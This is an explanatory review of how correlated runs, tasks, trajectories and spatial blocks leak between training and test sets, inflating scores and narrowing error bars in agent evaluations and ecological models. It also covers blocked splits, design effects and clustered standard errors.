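# Correlated Episodes, Environments and Trajectories Shared Between Training and Test Sets in Agent Evaluation

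## How correlated data leak between training and test sets

Researchers usually hold some data out of training and use a predictive system's score on this test set to estimate how well it will do on data not yet collected. The estimate is sound as long as the test data are related to the training data in the same way the future data will be. It is often unreliable when observations come in groups, such as several measurements of one patient, several photographs of one street, or several attempts at one problem. Observations in a group are correlated, meaning that they resemble each other. If some fall into the training set and others into the test set, a system can score well by recognising the group. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, because information about the test set has reached the system during training.

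Researchers in ecology and medicine have long faced this problem. It now also occurs in evaluations of AI agents and of classifiers that read agents' logs for signs of failure or misconduct. An agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as opening files, running code or steering a car, and observes the result of each action before taking the next.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other only once. Both tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults for agents to repair, and concern Django, a framework for building websites. An engineer who wants a classifier to predict from a log whether an attempt will fail might randomly assign sixteen of the twenty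 logs to training and four to testing. A typical test log would then have seven or eight other attempts at the same task in the training set. Every log of a task contains the same fault report, so the classifier only needs to learn which task is which. If it predicts failure for every attempt at the hard task and success for every attempt at the easy one, it will be right about nine times in ten. But it will not have learned what a failing attempt looks like, so it will have no basis for predicting failure on a third task.

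Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a predictor that never reads the logs. It gives each run the failure rate of its task, which is 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. They score it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The twenty runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In another 18, both runs are from the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.900, but within either task the AUROC is exactly 0.500.

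An engineer can use the 0.900 figure to decide which of these two tasks deserves another attempt, but not to decide whether to stop a failing attempt halfway or to make predictions about other tasks. The effect is not limited to small examples. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) reports a gain of 0.085 in predicting the failure of coding agents, which became a loss of 0.011 once no task had runs in both the training and test sets.

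### Units, blocks and splits

Records of agents have several layers, and two observations can share any of them.

| Unit | Meaning | What observations in the same unit share |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One action by the agent and the response to it | (the smallest unit) |
| Episode, or run | One complete attempt at a task by an agent | Everything that happened earlier in the attempt |
| Task | One problem to solve | Difficulty, wording, files |
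| Template | The pattern from which an author makes several tasks, such as a flight booking with the city and date changed | Structure, and often the solution |
| Environment | The simulated or real setting in which agents attempt tasks | Tools, layout, rules |
| Source | The dataset, software project or laboratory that supplied the material | Authors, formatting, habits of selection |

Researchers working with games and robots tend to say "episode", and those working with language models say "run". A trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did in one episode. For language models, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines it as the whole sequence of messages in a run, including tool replies and the model's own output. In game environments, a program generates many instances of the game from random seeds, and the instance fixed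 by one seed is called a level.

Real collections group their data in several layers at once. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, supporting software and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories of only 500 problems. The layers need not nest within one another. For example, two of these trajectories may share a task, a model, both or neither. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of jobs that AI can complete, using tasks that fall into three suites and 79 families, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes.

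Autocorrelation is the tendency of observations close in time, space or origin to resemble each other more than distant ones. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (Rolf, 2023) defines it for two places on a map as the expected product of their values divided by the product of their standard deviations. This is the ordinary correlation when the values average zero.

A block is a set of observations that share a source of dependence. A random split assigns each observation to training or test by chance, regardless of what it shares with the others. If 100 tasks have ten runs each and 200 of the 1,000 runs are set aside at random for testing, the chance that a given test run has no other run of the same task in training is less than one in two million. A blocked split keeps each block wholly on one side, for instance by putting all runs of 80 tasks in training and all runs of the other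 20 in test. When blocks have no sharp edge, such as stretches of a long episode or of a road, the analyst can add a buffer by removing training data that lie too close to a test observation. Any of these splits can be used in cross-validation, which repeats the split so that each part of the data serves once as the test set.

The choice of split determines what the score measures. Every test has a target population, the full set of situations the analyst wants to draw a conclusion about. That population may lie within the conditions the training data cover (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). The difference between a system's score on training conditions and on held-out ones is its generalization gap. Rolf warns that splitting data by distance can understate performance, because it forces the system to extrapolate even where it will later be used to interpolate.

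Even with a blocked split, a classifier can learn general signs of a hard task, such as a long or vague fault report. These signs are real knowledge because they carry over to new tasks, but they do not help it tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues keep each task on one side of the split when they train predictors on logs, and they separately compare runs of the same task with each other.

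### How a shared block raises the score

Correlation does two separate kinds of damage: the average score can come out too good, and the error bars around it can come out too narrow. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, describe both for ecological data and recommend blocked cross-validation. Either can occur without the other, and they call for different remedies. A small model shows where the inflated average comes from. Write the result of a run as

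y = overall mean + block effect + noise

The block effect is the same for all runs of one task and varies between tasks with variance B. The noise is drawn anew for each run and has variance E. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, use this model as their simplest example, with extra terms for measured features of each observation. Without those features, and with independent block effects, nothing about one task helps with another, so any skill shown in a test must come from recognising the task.

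Suppose the training set contains m runs of a task, the predictor can tell which ones they are, and the overall mean is known. The average of the m results equals the overall mean, plus the block effect, plus the average of m noise terms. As a measurement of the block effect it has an error variance of E/m. The best linear predictor takes the distance of this average from the overall mean and multiplies it by mB/(E + mB), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with m. After this step an uncertainty of BE/(E + mB) about the block effect remains. A new run then adds its own noise, which no predictor can know in advance, and so the expected squared error is

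E + BE/(E + mB)

If a task has no runs in the training set, the predictor can do no better than predicting the overall mean, so its expected squared error is B + E.

If B = E = 0.5 and m = 4, the total variance is 1 and the error on a new run of a known task is 0.5 + 0.25/2.5 = 0.60. R-squared, the share of the variance that the predictions account for, is therefore 0.40. On a new task, the error is 1.0 and R-squared is 0. The predictor has only stored four results per task, but it would get a respectable score under a random split. R-squared on known tasks is 0.25 with one training run per task and 0.44 with eight, and it never exceeds 0.50, however many runs there are.

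That ceiling is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between blocks:

intraclass correlation = B/(B + E)

The R-squared that a predictor can get from recognition alone is this number times the multiplier from above. Written in terms of the intraclass correlation, the multiplier is m × ICC/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC). *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the same expression for another purpose, as the reliability of an average over several runs when one compares configurations of an agent. So an analyst can work out the scope for this kind of inflation before training anything. It takes an estimate of how much the tasks differ and a count of the siblings that each test run has in training. (Other features can of course add real skill on top, and the score alone won't show how much of it is which.)

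The same scheme applies to success and failure, scored as 1 and 0. B is then the variance of success rates across tasks, E is the average variance of outcomes within a task, and the squared error is that of a predicted probability of success.

Each additional level of grouping in the data adds a term to the variance. Suppose that of a total variance of 1, differences between software projects account for 0.2, differences between tasks within a project for 0.3 and noise for 0.5. An engineer holds out whole tasks, but every project contributes enough training tasks to estimate its effect precisely. The mean squared error on a held-out task is then 0.8, and R-squared is 0.2. That R-squared is accurate for new tasks from the same projects, but it should be 0 for a new project. Splitting by task still leaks information about projects from the training set to the test set.

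### What decides the size of the bias

The model above allows the predictor a graceful retreat: on an unknown task it falls back on the overall mean. Real systems may not do so, and a more general calculation shows what happens then. Let the predictor be linear, which means that it multiplies each training outcome by a weight and adds up the products, perhaps with a constant. Collect the weights in a list h. Let c be the list of covariances between each training outcome and the test outcome, and write h′c for the sum of the products of their entries. The expected squared error has four parts:

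error = variance of the test outcome + variance of the prediction + (difference of their means)² − 2h′c

If the test outcomes in a random split and the outcomes in later use have the same mean and variance, and the training data and weights are alike, the first three parts are equal in both settings. Only c differs. Subtract one error from the other, and the amount by which the random split understates the error in use is

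2h′(c_split − c_new)

For fixed weights, this is the result that Rabinowicz and Rosset prove for cross-validation. They average it over the folds and the measured features, and propose adding the average to the ordinary cross-validation error as a correction.

In the example, with four training runs and a multiplier of 0.8, each training outcome of the task has a weight of 0.2. Its covariance is B, or 0.5, with a new run of the same task and 0 with a run of an unrelated task. The gap is 2 × 4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.8. This is twice the gap of 0.4 found earlier because the predictor's weights are fixed, so it still applies the four old results to the new task. Its error there is 1.4, compared with 1.0 if it predicted the overall mean. A classifier makes the same mistake when it treats an unfamiliar task as a familiar one because the two look alike. Leakage can therefore hide that a predictor is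 worse than the overall mean on new tasks, not just that it is no better.

The identity requires squared-error loss and a predictor that is linear in the training outcomes, with weights that do not depend on those outcomes. The training sets and the test outcomes must each have the same overall distribution in the split as in use, so the identity fails if new tasks are harder on average than the old ones. Rabinowicz and Rosset leave that case, including extrapolation, to further research. The correction also requires knowing or estimating the covariances. Estimating them reduced accuracy little in their simulations. With 400 observations in eight clusters, the corrected estimate averaged about 60.1 against a true error of 60.0, whether they supplied the variances or estimated them.

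Another theorem by Rabinowicz and Rosset makes much weaker assumptions. It shows that cross-validation is unbiased for any learning algorithm if the training and test parts of a split have the same joint distribution as the training data and future data will have in use, ignoring the small loss from training on slightly fewer data. On this account, correlation causes bias only when it differs between the split and actual use. A company that will run the same 50 maintenance jobs every night can split its logs at random and trust the average score, because tomorrow's runs, like today's test runs, will repeat jobs that appear in the training data. Rabinowicz and Rosset say that the literature, including Roberts and colleagues, is often wrong to treat random splits as unsuitable wherever data are correlated.

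Hiding the block labels from the system does not remove the bias. Rabinowicz and Rosset show this for generalized least squares, a form of regression that fits only general coefficients and makes no estimate for individual blocks. The coefficients still absorb some of the block effects in the training data, which improves the model's score under a random split. This can lead to choosing the wrong model, as in their example with Black Friday purchases from a retail store. They trained on all the transactions of 100 customers to predict the purchases of new customers, and repeated the exercise 50 times. The model that did best on new customers used only the product category, but ordinary cross-validation gave a better score to a larger model that also used traits such as age, gender and marital status. Those traits stay the same across all of a customer's purchases, so they can partly identify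 the customer, just as the wording of a task can partly identify the task in an agent's log.

Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the argument beyond linear predictors and squared error. They consider any loss that equals a function of the prediction, minus the outcome times a second function of the prediction, plus a function of the outcome. Every loss for a yes-or-no outcome has this form. The bias is again a difference of two covariances, now between the outcome and that second function. For plain accuracy, with predictions of 0 or 1, the second function is twice the prediction minus one. AUROC does not have this form because it compares pairs of observations, so they correct the true-positive and false-positive rates at each threshold and then recompute the area under the curve.

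Outside simple cases, Yuval and Rosset estimate the correction by generating artificial outcomes from a fitted model of the correlation and retraining the predictor on each artificial dataset. This takes a lot of compute for a large network, though they offer approximations that take less. The estimate also relies heavily on the fitted model being accurate. Holding out blocks requires neither the retraining nor the model, but it requires choosing the right blocks.

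### Error bars that are too narrow

The error bars can be wrong even when no test task appears in training and the average score is an unbiased estimate for new tasks. This is because ten runs of one task carry less information about tasks in general than one run each of ten tasks.

Take k tasks with m runs each, n = km runs in all. The average of all the results varies from sample to sample for two reasons. The block effects average out over k tasks and contribute B/k. The noise averages out over all the runs and contributes E/(km). Add the two and divide by (B + E)/n, the variance that n independent runs would have, and the result is

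design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With 100 tasks, ten runs each and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent runs. A standard error calculated as if all 1,000 were independent is too small by a factor of 2.3. More runs of the same tasks hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 200 independent runs. Adding another 100 tasks with ten runs each would double the equivalent number from 182 to about 364.

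Intraclass correlations of this size are common. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that tests reasoning and tool use. The correlations ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest level, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. On the 86 middle-level questions, GPT-5 scored 54.2%, with an intraclass correlation of 0.745. The design effect is therefore about 48, so the 5,504 runs gave roughly as much information as 115 independent ones. The published 95% interval of 44.9% to 63.5% is consistent with that number. Treating all the runs as independent would have given 54.2% plus or minus 1.3 points. The paper prints a formula that does this, dividing by the total number of runs, but its reported intervals are far wider and evidently do not come from that formula.

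Estimates of the intraclass correlation can be too high when each task has only a few runs. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the task averages as the variance between tasks. With m runs per task, the variance of those averages is B + E/m on average, where B is the true variance between tasks and E is the variance between runs of the same task. Their estimate for GPT-4o on the easiest level falls from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64, and the E/m term accounts for nearly all of the fall. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* corrects for this term. Its blocks are configurations of an agent on one task, and it cautions that pooling raw scores from several tasks would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations and inflate the result.

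Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high intraclass correlation as a good sign, because it means that the agent behaves consistently from one attempt to the next. For a test designer, it also means that an agent gains more from recognising a task and that repeated runs of the same task add less information. Mustahsan and colleagues accordingly recommend using as many tasks as possible, with few runs each, when the total number of runs is fixed. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

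The spread between repeated passes through a benchmark measures only the part of a score's uncertainty that comes from noise, though people sometimes take it for the full uncertainty. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten passes through SWE-bench Verified with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One of their agents, the coding model DeepSWE-preview with the supporting software R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. Each pass averages 500 runs, so the noise variance of a single run must be about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance of a success-or-failure outcome with this average is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23. The intraclass correlation is therefore roughly one half, though ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

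The standard error of the 34.4% depends on whether the result is meant to describe only these 500 tasks or a wider population they were sampled from. For these tasks alone, only the noise between runs matters, so the standard error is 1.5 points divided by the square root of ten, or about 0.5 points. For the wider population, it is about 1.6 points. Pooling all 5,000 runs as if they were independent gives 0.7 points, which is wrong in both cases.

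### Dependence in time

Steps within an episode do not fall into equal blocks. Their resemblance fades with distance, and the simplest model of this is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each value equals r times the previous one (both measured from the mean) plus fresh noise. Values k steps apart then have a correlation of r^k. To get the variance of an average over n steps, add up the covariances of all pairs. In a long series the sum approaches the variance for independent steps multiplied by (1 + r)/(1 − r). The number of independent steps that would be equally informative is therefore about

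n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With r = 0.9, a thousand steps are worth about 53.

Leakage also inflates the average score. If an analyst splits the steps of an episode at random, many test steps will have both their neighbours in the training set. In this process, the best linear prediction from those two neighbours leaves (1 − r²)/(1 + r²) of the total variance unexplained. For r = 0.9 that is about 0.10, so a model can reach an R-squared of about 0.90 just by interpolating between neighbours. Leaving a buffer of 30 steps on each side of a test step lowers that R-squared to below 0.01.

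The buffer works only because the correlation in this process fades as steps get further apart. An agent caught in a loop may return to nearly the same state every 40 steps, and a buffer of 30 steps won't prevent that overlap. A whole episode can also share a fixed influence, such as the difficulty of its task or the weather on the day of a drive. This influence correlates the first and last steps as strongly as neighbouring ones, so no buffer inside the episode removes it. The analyst has to hold out the whole episode, or everything recorded under the same influence.

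### Clustered standard errors

Blocks in real tests are unequal in size, and nobody knows the intraclass correlation beforehand. Social scientists have long used a formula that needs neither equal blocks nor a separate estimate of the correlation, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought it to the evaluation of language models. A cluster here is a block of questions. Start from the ordinary squared standard error, which treats all questions as independent. Then take every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, multiply the two deviations from the average score, add up the products over all clusters, and divide by the square of the number of questions:

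clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over pairs in the same cluster

If questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, but if the questions are unrelated, the products cancel. With equal clusters of m questions, there are n(m − 1) within-cluster pairs, each with an expected product of about the intraclass correlation times the variance, and the formula reduces to the design effect.

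Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88. This implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the ratio was only 1.10, so the adjustment can also be small. These values cannot be determined from the list of questions alone.

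Repeated runs of the same question also form a cluster. When a model answers each question several times, Miller warns against computing a pooled standard error over all the answers. Instead, the scores for each question should be averaged, and the standard error computed across those averages. When two agents attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends working with the difference between their scores on each task. Whatever makes a task hard for both agents cancels in the difference, and the comparison is usually more precise than either score alone. If the tasks come in groups, the standard error of the differences also needs to be clustered by group. *evalci* (2026) packages these calculations, which use decades-old methods, as a software library for language-model tests.

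The analyst chooses what counts as a cluster in the formula, and should base that choice on the claim. With ten runs of each of 100 tasks made from 20 templates, the analyst should cluster by task for a claim about more tasks from those templates, and by template for a claim about new templates. In METR's collection, the same reasoning would mean clustering by the 79 families for a claim about new task families. A claim about new suites would leave three clusters, and the formula is unreliable with so few because it estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves.

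## The case for holding out whole blocks

The usual remedy for an inflated average score is a different split, since clustered standard errors do not correct it. Many ecologists routinely hold out whole blocks. Roberts and colleagues recommend this wherever a dataset has a dependence structure, even if the fitted model's errors look uncorrelated or the model allows for the correlation, because correlation affects a fitted model in two ways and the usual checks detect only one of them.

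### Why clean residuals prove little

A residual is the difference between an observed value and the model's prediction. If a model lacks an important variable that changes gradually over space or time, neighbouring residuals will resemble each other. This dependence makes error bars too narrow. An analyst can detect it by plotting the correlation of residuals against distance, and account for it with established methods such as mixed models, which give each group its own adjustment.

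The other effect does not show up in such a plot. Roberts and colleagues imagine yearly counts of an antelope population, with yearly rainfall as the predictor. The population also depends on unmeasured influences that change over the years, and in a single series some of these will change along with rainfall. The fitted effect of rainfall then includes theirs. This shrinks the residuals and removes their pattern, so the model looks better than it is. It may fail completely in a period when rainfall and the unmeasured influences no longer change together.

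In another of their examples, hyenas of the same clan move together, and different clans keep to areas with different tree cover. Tree cover therefore partly indicates clan membership, and a model that seems to have learned how hyenas respond to trees may instead have learned to tell the clans apart. The customer traits in Rabinowicz and Rosset's retail data had the same effect.

A random split can't expose this, since the test observations come from the same years and the same clans, where the accidental link still holds. Mixed models and similar methods don't remove it either, because they assume that the predictors are unrelated to the grouping, which is seldom true in ecology. Many popular machine-learning methods, including neural networks and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees), don't account for dependence between observations.

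### Simulated landscapes

Blocked splits consistently give worse scores than random ones, but this difference alone doesn't show which score is right. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that few earlier studies had compared either score with the true value, so they simulated a case in which they could calculate it.

They generated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. A species' abundance depended in complicated ways on four environmental variables that varied smoothly across the map. They trained a random forest on each landscape and used it to predict abundance on the other 99, which followed the same ecological rules but were arranged differently. They called the average error on those 99 the "ideal" error. No place appears in more than one landscape, so recognising places does not help with these predictions.

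They then tried to estimate this error from one landscape at a time. They used random splits, blocks of 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 25 by 50 cells, and buffered leave-one-out cross-validation. The last method tests on a single cell, trains on all cells beyond a given radius (here 5, 8 or 10 cells), and repeats this for other test cells. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (2024) traces it to work on sequential data by Burman and colleagues in 1994, which Telford and Birks (2009) and Le Rest and colleagues (2014) adapted to maps. The method's main drawback is that it requires training a new model for every test point.

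Random splits gave errors that were much too low. Blocks and buffers both came far closer to the ideal error, especially after the researchers dropped test cells whose environmental conditions were absent from the training data. The residuals were correlated up to about 10 cells apart. A buffer of that radius was enough, but blocks had to be much larger.

The difference is a matter of geometry. A buffer keeps every test point at least its own width away from the training data, whereas the points along the edge of a block have training data next door. Take a square block of side L, surrounded by training data, and let a be the range of the autocorrelation. If L is no more than 2a, every point in the block lies within range of the training data. For larger blocks, the share of points out of range is

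(1 − 2a/L)²

In a square block of width L, the share of points farther than the correlation range a from every edge is (1 − 2a/L)². This is 25% for a block four times as wide as the range and 64% for one ten times as wide. The average point in the block is only L/6 from the nearest edge. For a stretch of road or a segment of a long episode, which has only two ends, the share is 1 − 2a/L. Points closer to an edge can still be correlated with training data just outside the block. Adding a buffer around the block solves this but removes some training data.

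### Forty-three elk

An agent's trajectory resembles an animal's track. Each position depends on the one before it, and the whole track reflects the habits of one individual and the ground it covers. Roberts and colleagues used satellite tracks of 43 female elk in Alberta, Canada, to fit a resource selection function, a model that scores places by how strongly the animals favour them. They compared the elk's positions with random points from the animals' home ranges, using the environment at each point as predictors in a mixed model that gave each elk its own baseline.

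To test the model, they sorted places into bins by predicted score and counted how many of the withheld positions fell into each bin, adjusting for the bin's area. The result is the rank correlation between the order of the bins and these counts. It equals 1 if elk use each bin more heavily than the one below it. They divided the data into five parts in three different ways:

| Split | What each part contains | What training and test data share |
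|---|---|---|
| By position | A fifth of every elk's positions | The same animals, often minutes or hours apart |
| By animal | All positions of some elk | Possibly the same ground |
| By animal and range | All positions of some elk, whose home ranges do not overlap with those in other parts | Neither animals nor ground |

The model's performance appeared outstanding when the data were split by position, as it did when the model was tested on its own training data. When the researchers held out whole animals, the correlation was notably lower on average and varied much more from one part to the next. It did not fall further when they also separated the home ranges. The individual baselines in the mixed model had not prevented the inflated performance estimates. The estimated habitat preferences were similar on average under all the splits, but they varied more when whole animals were held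 out, which gives a more realistic idea of their uncertainty.

Nobody knows the true score for all elk in the region, so this study cannot show that the blocked estimate is exactly right. But a score on animals absent from training directly measures how well the model works on animals without a tracker, which is what a wildlife manager would want to know. The split by position measures how well the model fills gaps in tracks it already has. Similarly, splitting the steps of an agent's runs at random measures how well a model fills gaps in runs it has already seen.

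Comparing the two blocked splits also shows the level at which the dependence ends. Roberts and colleagues conclude that elk with overlapping ranges behaved no more alike than any other two elk, so holding out animals was enough. That result may not extend to groups with more in common, such as hyenas in one clan or ten runs of one agent at one task. With agent logs, an analyst can repeat the comparison by holding out steps, then runs, then tasks, then environments, and seeing where the score stops falling. The method only works for levels that vary within the data. All 43 elk lived in Alberta, so their tracks can't show how the model would do elsewhere. *Modeling broad scale patterns of elk summer resource selection* (2022) goes a level higher, fitting separate models for nine populations in southwestern Montana and testing each one both within and among populations.

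A model can also pass such a test. *Validation of Elk Resource Selection Models with Spatially Independent Data* (Coe, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that predicted and observed use by elk correlated well in spring and in late summer or early autumn, when forage was limited.

### Choosing the wrong model

Inflated scores would do less harm if every model's score rose equally, because the best model would still rank first. Roberts and colleagues tested whether selection methods still find the right model, using 50 simulated species. Related species tend to resemble each other, so they form blocks by descent. Body mass followed a three-parameter curve in latitude, plus errors that were more alike in closely related species. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, fitted eight regressions of increasing complexity each time, and counted how often each selection method picked the one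 with the correct form.

Random cross-validation, leave-one-out without a buffer, and ordinary regression with a standard penalty for extra parameters picked the right curve in only 12 to 18% of the simulations. They usually picked one that was too complex, because extra bends let a regression follow particular families of species, which improves its score under a random split. Generalized least squares, a regression that includes the correlation between relatives, did best, at 60%. Blocked and buffered cross-validation also did well. However, the simulated errors followed exactly the kind of correlation that generalized least squares assumes, which gave it an advantage, and its estimates of predictive error were still too optimistic. Blocks and sufficiently wide buffers gave better error estimates, although five-fold blocking and the widest buffer overestimated the error.

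The choice of split changes the selected model in real data too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validation matters in species distribution models*, tuned models of where goatfish live, once with random and once with spatial cross-validation. The two methods led to different settings for 57 of 60 species. The average score, on an index from −1 to 1, was 0.841 with random splits and 0.752 with spatial ones. On average, the models marked about 3.1 million square kilometres as suitable for a species with random splits and 3.4 million with spatial ones. Huang and colleagues had no independent data, and they say it remains unclear which method yields models that transfer better. Only simulations, such as the one with 50 species, show which choice is correct.

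### A map of forest biomass

A striking example of inflation comes from maps of the carbon stored in tropical forests. Two widely used maps, both based on models with good validation scores, show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) blame the validation in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They repeated the usual method with an unusually large set of field data, covering 11.8 million trees in five countries. After filtering, they had 28,225 one-kilometre squares with a known biomass. A random forest predicted the biomass of each square from nine satellite measurements of reflected light and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

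Random ten-fold cross-validation made the biomass map look useful, with an R-squared of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the average. But biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, and the field data came in dense clusters, so nearly every test square had close neighbours in the training set. When the researchers grouped the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 km across and held out one cluster at a time, R-squared fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Always predicting the training average gave an error of 82 tonnes, so the 36 predictors reduced the error by only about 5%.

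Ploton and colleagues also used buffered leave-one-out cross-validation, with 1,000 test squares and radii from 0 to 150 km in steps of 10 km. This shows how the score declines as the nearest training data move away:

| Distance to the nearest training data | R-squared |
|---|---|
| No buffer | 0.50 |
| About 50 km | about 0.15 |
| Beyond 100 km | close to 0 |

The clusters were wider than the range of the autocorrelation, but they gave about the same score as a 50 km buffer. Test squares near the edge of a cluster were still close to training squares, and Ploton and colleagues conclude that their clusters were too small to put every test square out of range.

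The curve could also have fallen because removing nearby squares removed the only training examples of certain conditions. The researchers therefore kept a test square only if its climate, terrain and satellite values still lay within the range of the training data under the widest buffer. This check treats each variable separately, so it would miss an unfamiliar combination of values that are each within range.

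They then trained a random forest on only each square's coordinates, and it did about as well as the full model at every buffer distance. They also predicted each square's coordinates from the satellite and environmental variables, with a typical error of about 25 km, well within the 120 km over which biomass is correlated. The model can therefore infer a square's approximate location from the predictors and estimate its biomass from nearby training squares. The residuals did not reveal this problem, because they showed no spatial pattern even under random cross-validation, as the antelope example would suggest.

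The coordinates-only model is a simple control that works in other fields as well. A global map of nematode worms had an R-squared of 0.86 with 73 predictors under random cross-validation, and Ploton and colleagues got 0.8 from the same data with coordinates alone. For agent logs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an equivalent predictor that uses each task's failure rate and nothing from the logs. If a full model barely beats such a control under a random split, its score is no evidence that it has learned anything else. The score doesn't rule that out either, since two models can reach similar scores by different routes. In the biomass study, the decline with distance shows that the model relied on location.

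Ploton and colleagues limit their conclusion in two ways. Using the satellite data differently, for example by tracking seasonal changes in reflected light, might predict biomass better. The published maps are also not necessarily wrong, though they may be no better than interpolating between sites with biomass measurements.

### What blocking can distort

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that blocking has a drawback. Places that are close together tend to have similar environments, so holding out a region may also hold out the only deserts or the only high mountains in the data. The model then has to extrapolate even if it is meant to interpolate, as Rolf also warned. *Cross-validation for Geospatial Data* (Wang, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect as a covariate shift created by the split, meaning that the training and test inputs have different distributions.

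Roberts and colleagues therefore separate two decisions that a spatial block merges into one. An analyst can block by structure, meaning place, time or group, and can also block by predictor space, meaning the values and combinations of the inputs. Their table of goals and splits shows when each combination gives a correct error:

| | Structure split at random | Structure split in blocks |
|---|---|---|
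| Predictor space split at random | Interpolation, if the data have no dependence | Interpolation, if the data have dependence |
| Predictor space split in blocks | Extrapolation, if the data have no dependence | Extrapolation, if the data have dependence |

For an agent, the structure might be the software project, and the predictor space might be the programming language. If every project in one language goes into the same block, the test combines new projects with a new language, and it is unclear which one caused a low score. Roberts and colleagues suggest making blocks no larger than necessary and spreading similar conditions across the folds, the groups of blocks that take turns as the test set. One way is to assign blocks to folds at random many times and keep the assignment in which the folds have the most similar inputs.

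Their study of Douglas-fir in western North America shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The residuals of a model predicting the tree's presence were essentially uncorrelated beyond about 220 km. Yet accuracy kept falling well beyond that distance from the nearest training data, and differences in climate seemed too small to explain the decline. The researchers suspect that competition, disease and local adaptation vary by region, and that the model had fitted local patterns that were not visible in the residuals. If so, the low scores correctly estimate accuracy in a new region but underestimate it for filling gaps in a region with good coverage.

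The body of the review also allows random splits in one case. If a model will only predict for the same places, periods or individuals on which it was trained, "random cross-validation may yield fair error estimates". This agrees with Rabinowicz and Rosset's theorem, so their criticism of the review fits its summary better than its body. The summary recommends blocks wherever dependence exists and omits the exception.

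When the intended use is unclear, Roberts and colleagues prefer to err on the side of blocking, because a slightly conservative score does little harm compared with unwarranted confidence. This argument depends on the score being only slightly conservative, and critics who work on map accuracy argue that blocking can be far too pessimistic. Some datasets can't be divided into independent blocks at all. This happens when the autocorrelation reaches farther than half the width of the study area, or when all the tracked animals move as one herd, since more positions from that herd can't show how the model does on another.

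### How large to make the blocks

Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*, repeated the landscape simulation with many more block sizes and buffers. They gave the random forest seven predictors, four of which had no bearing on the outcome and could only contribute to overfitting. The true errors averaged 0.715, and they counted how often each method's estimate fell within the middle 90% of those errors.

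| Method | Average error estimate, all settings | Within the target range, all settings | Within the target range, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of neighbouring cells | 0.743 | 37% | 60% |
| Discs around a cell | 0.641 | 32% | 60% |
| Rectangular blocks | 0.664 | 28% | 61% |
| Random folds | 0.440 | 2% | 2% |
| Single cells with a buffer | 0.429 | 1% | 7% |

The best results came from holding out a group of neighbouring cells with a buffer around it. This put the centre of the group 25 to 41% of the grid's width from the training data, while the outcome was correlated over about 25% of the width. Even at the best settings, two in five estimates missed the target range. Blocking removed most of the bias, but an estimate from a single landscape was still noisy.

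The poor result for single cells seems to contradict Roberts and colleagues, who found that a buffer as wide as the range was enough. Much of the conflict may come from how Mahoney and colleagues averaged the errors. They appear to have computed the root-mean-square error within each test set and then averaged over the sets. When a test set has one cell, its root-mean-square error is the absolute error for that cell. The average of absolute errors is about 20% below the root-mean-square error over all cells if the errors are normally distributed. The best buffered estimate of 0.524 would then correspond to about 0.66, much closer to the truth, so the table is weak evidence against buffers around single points.

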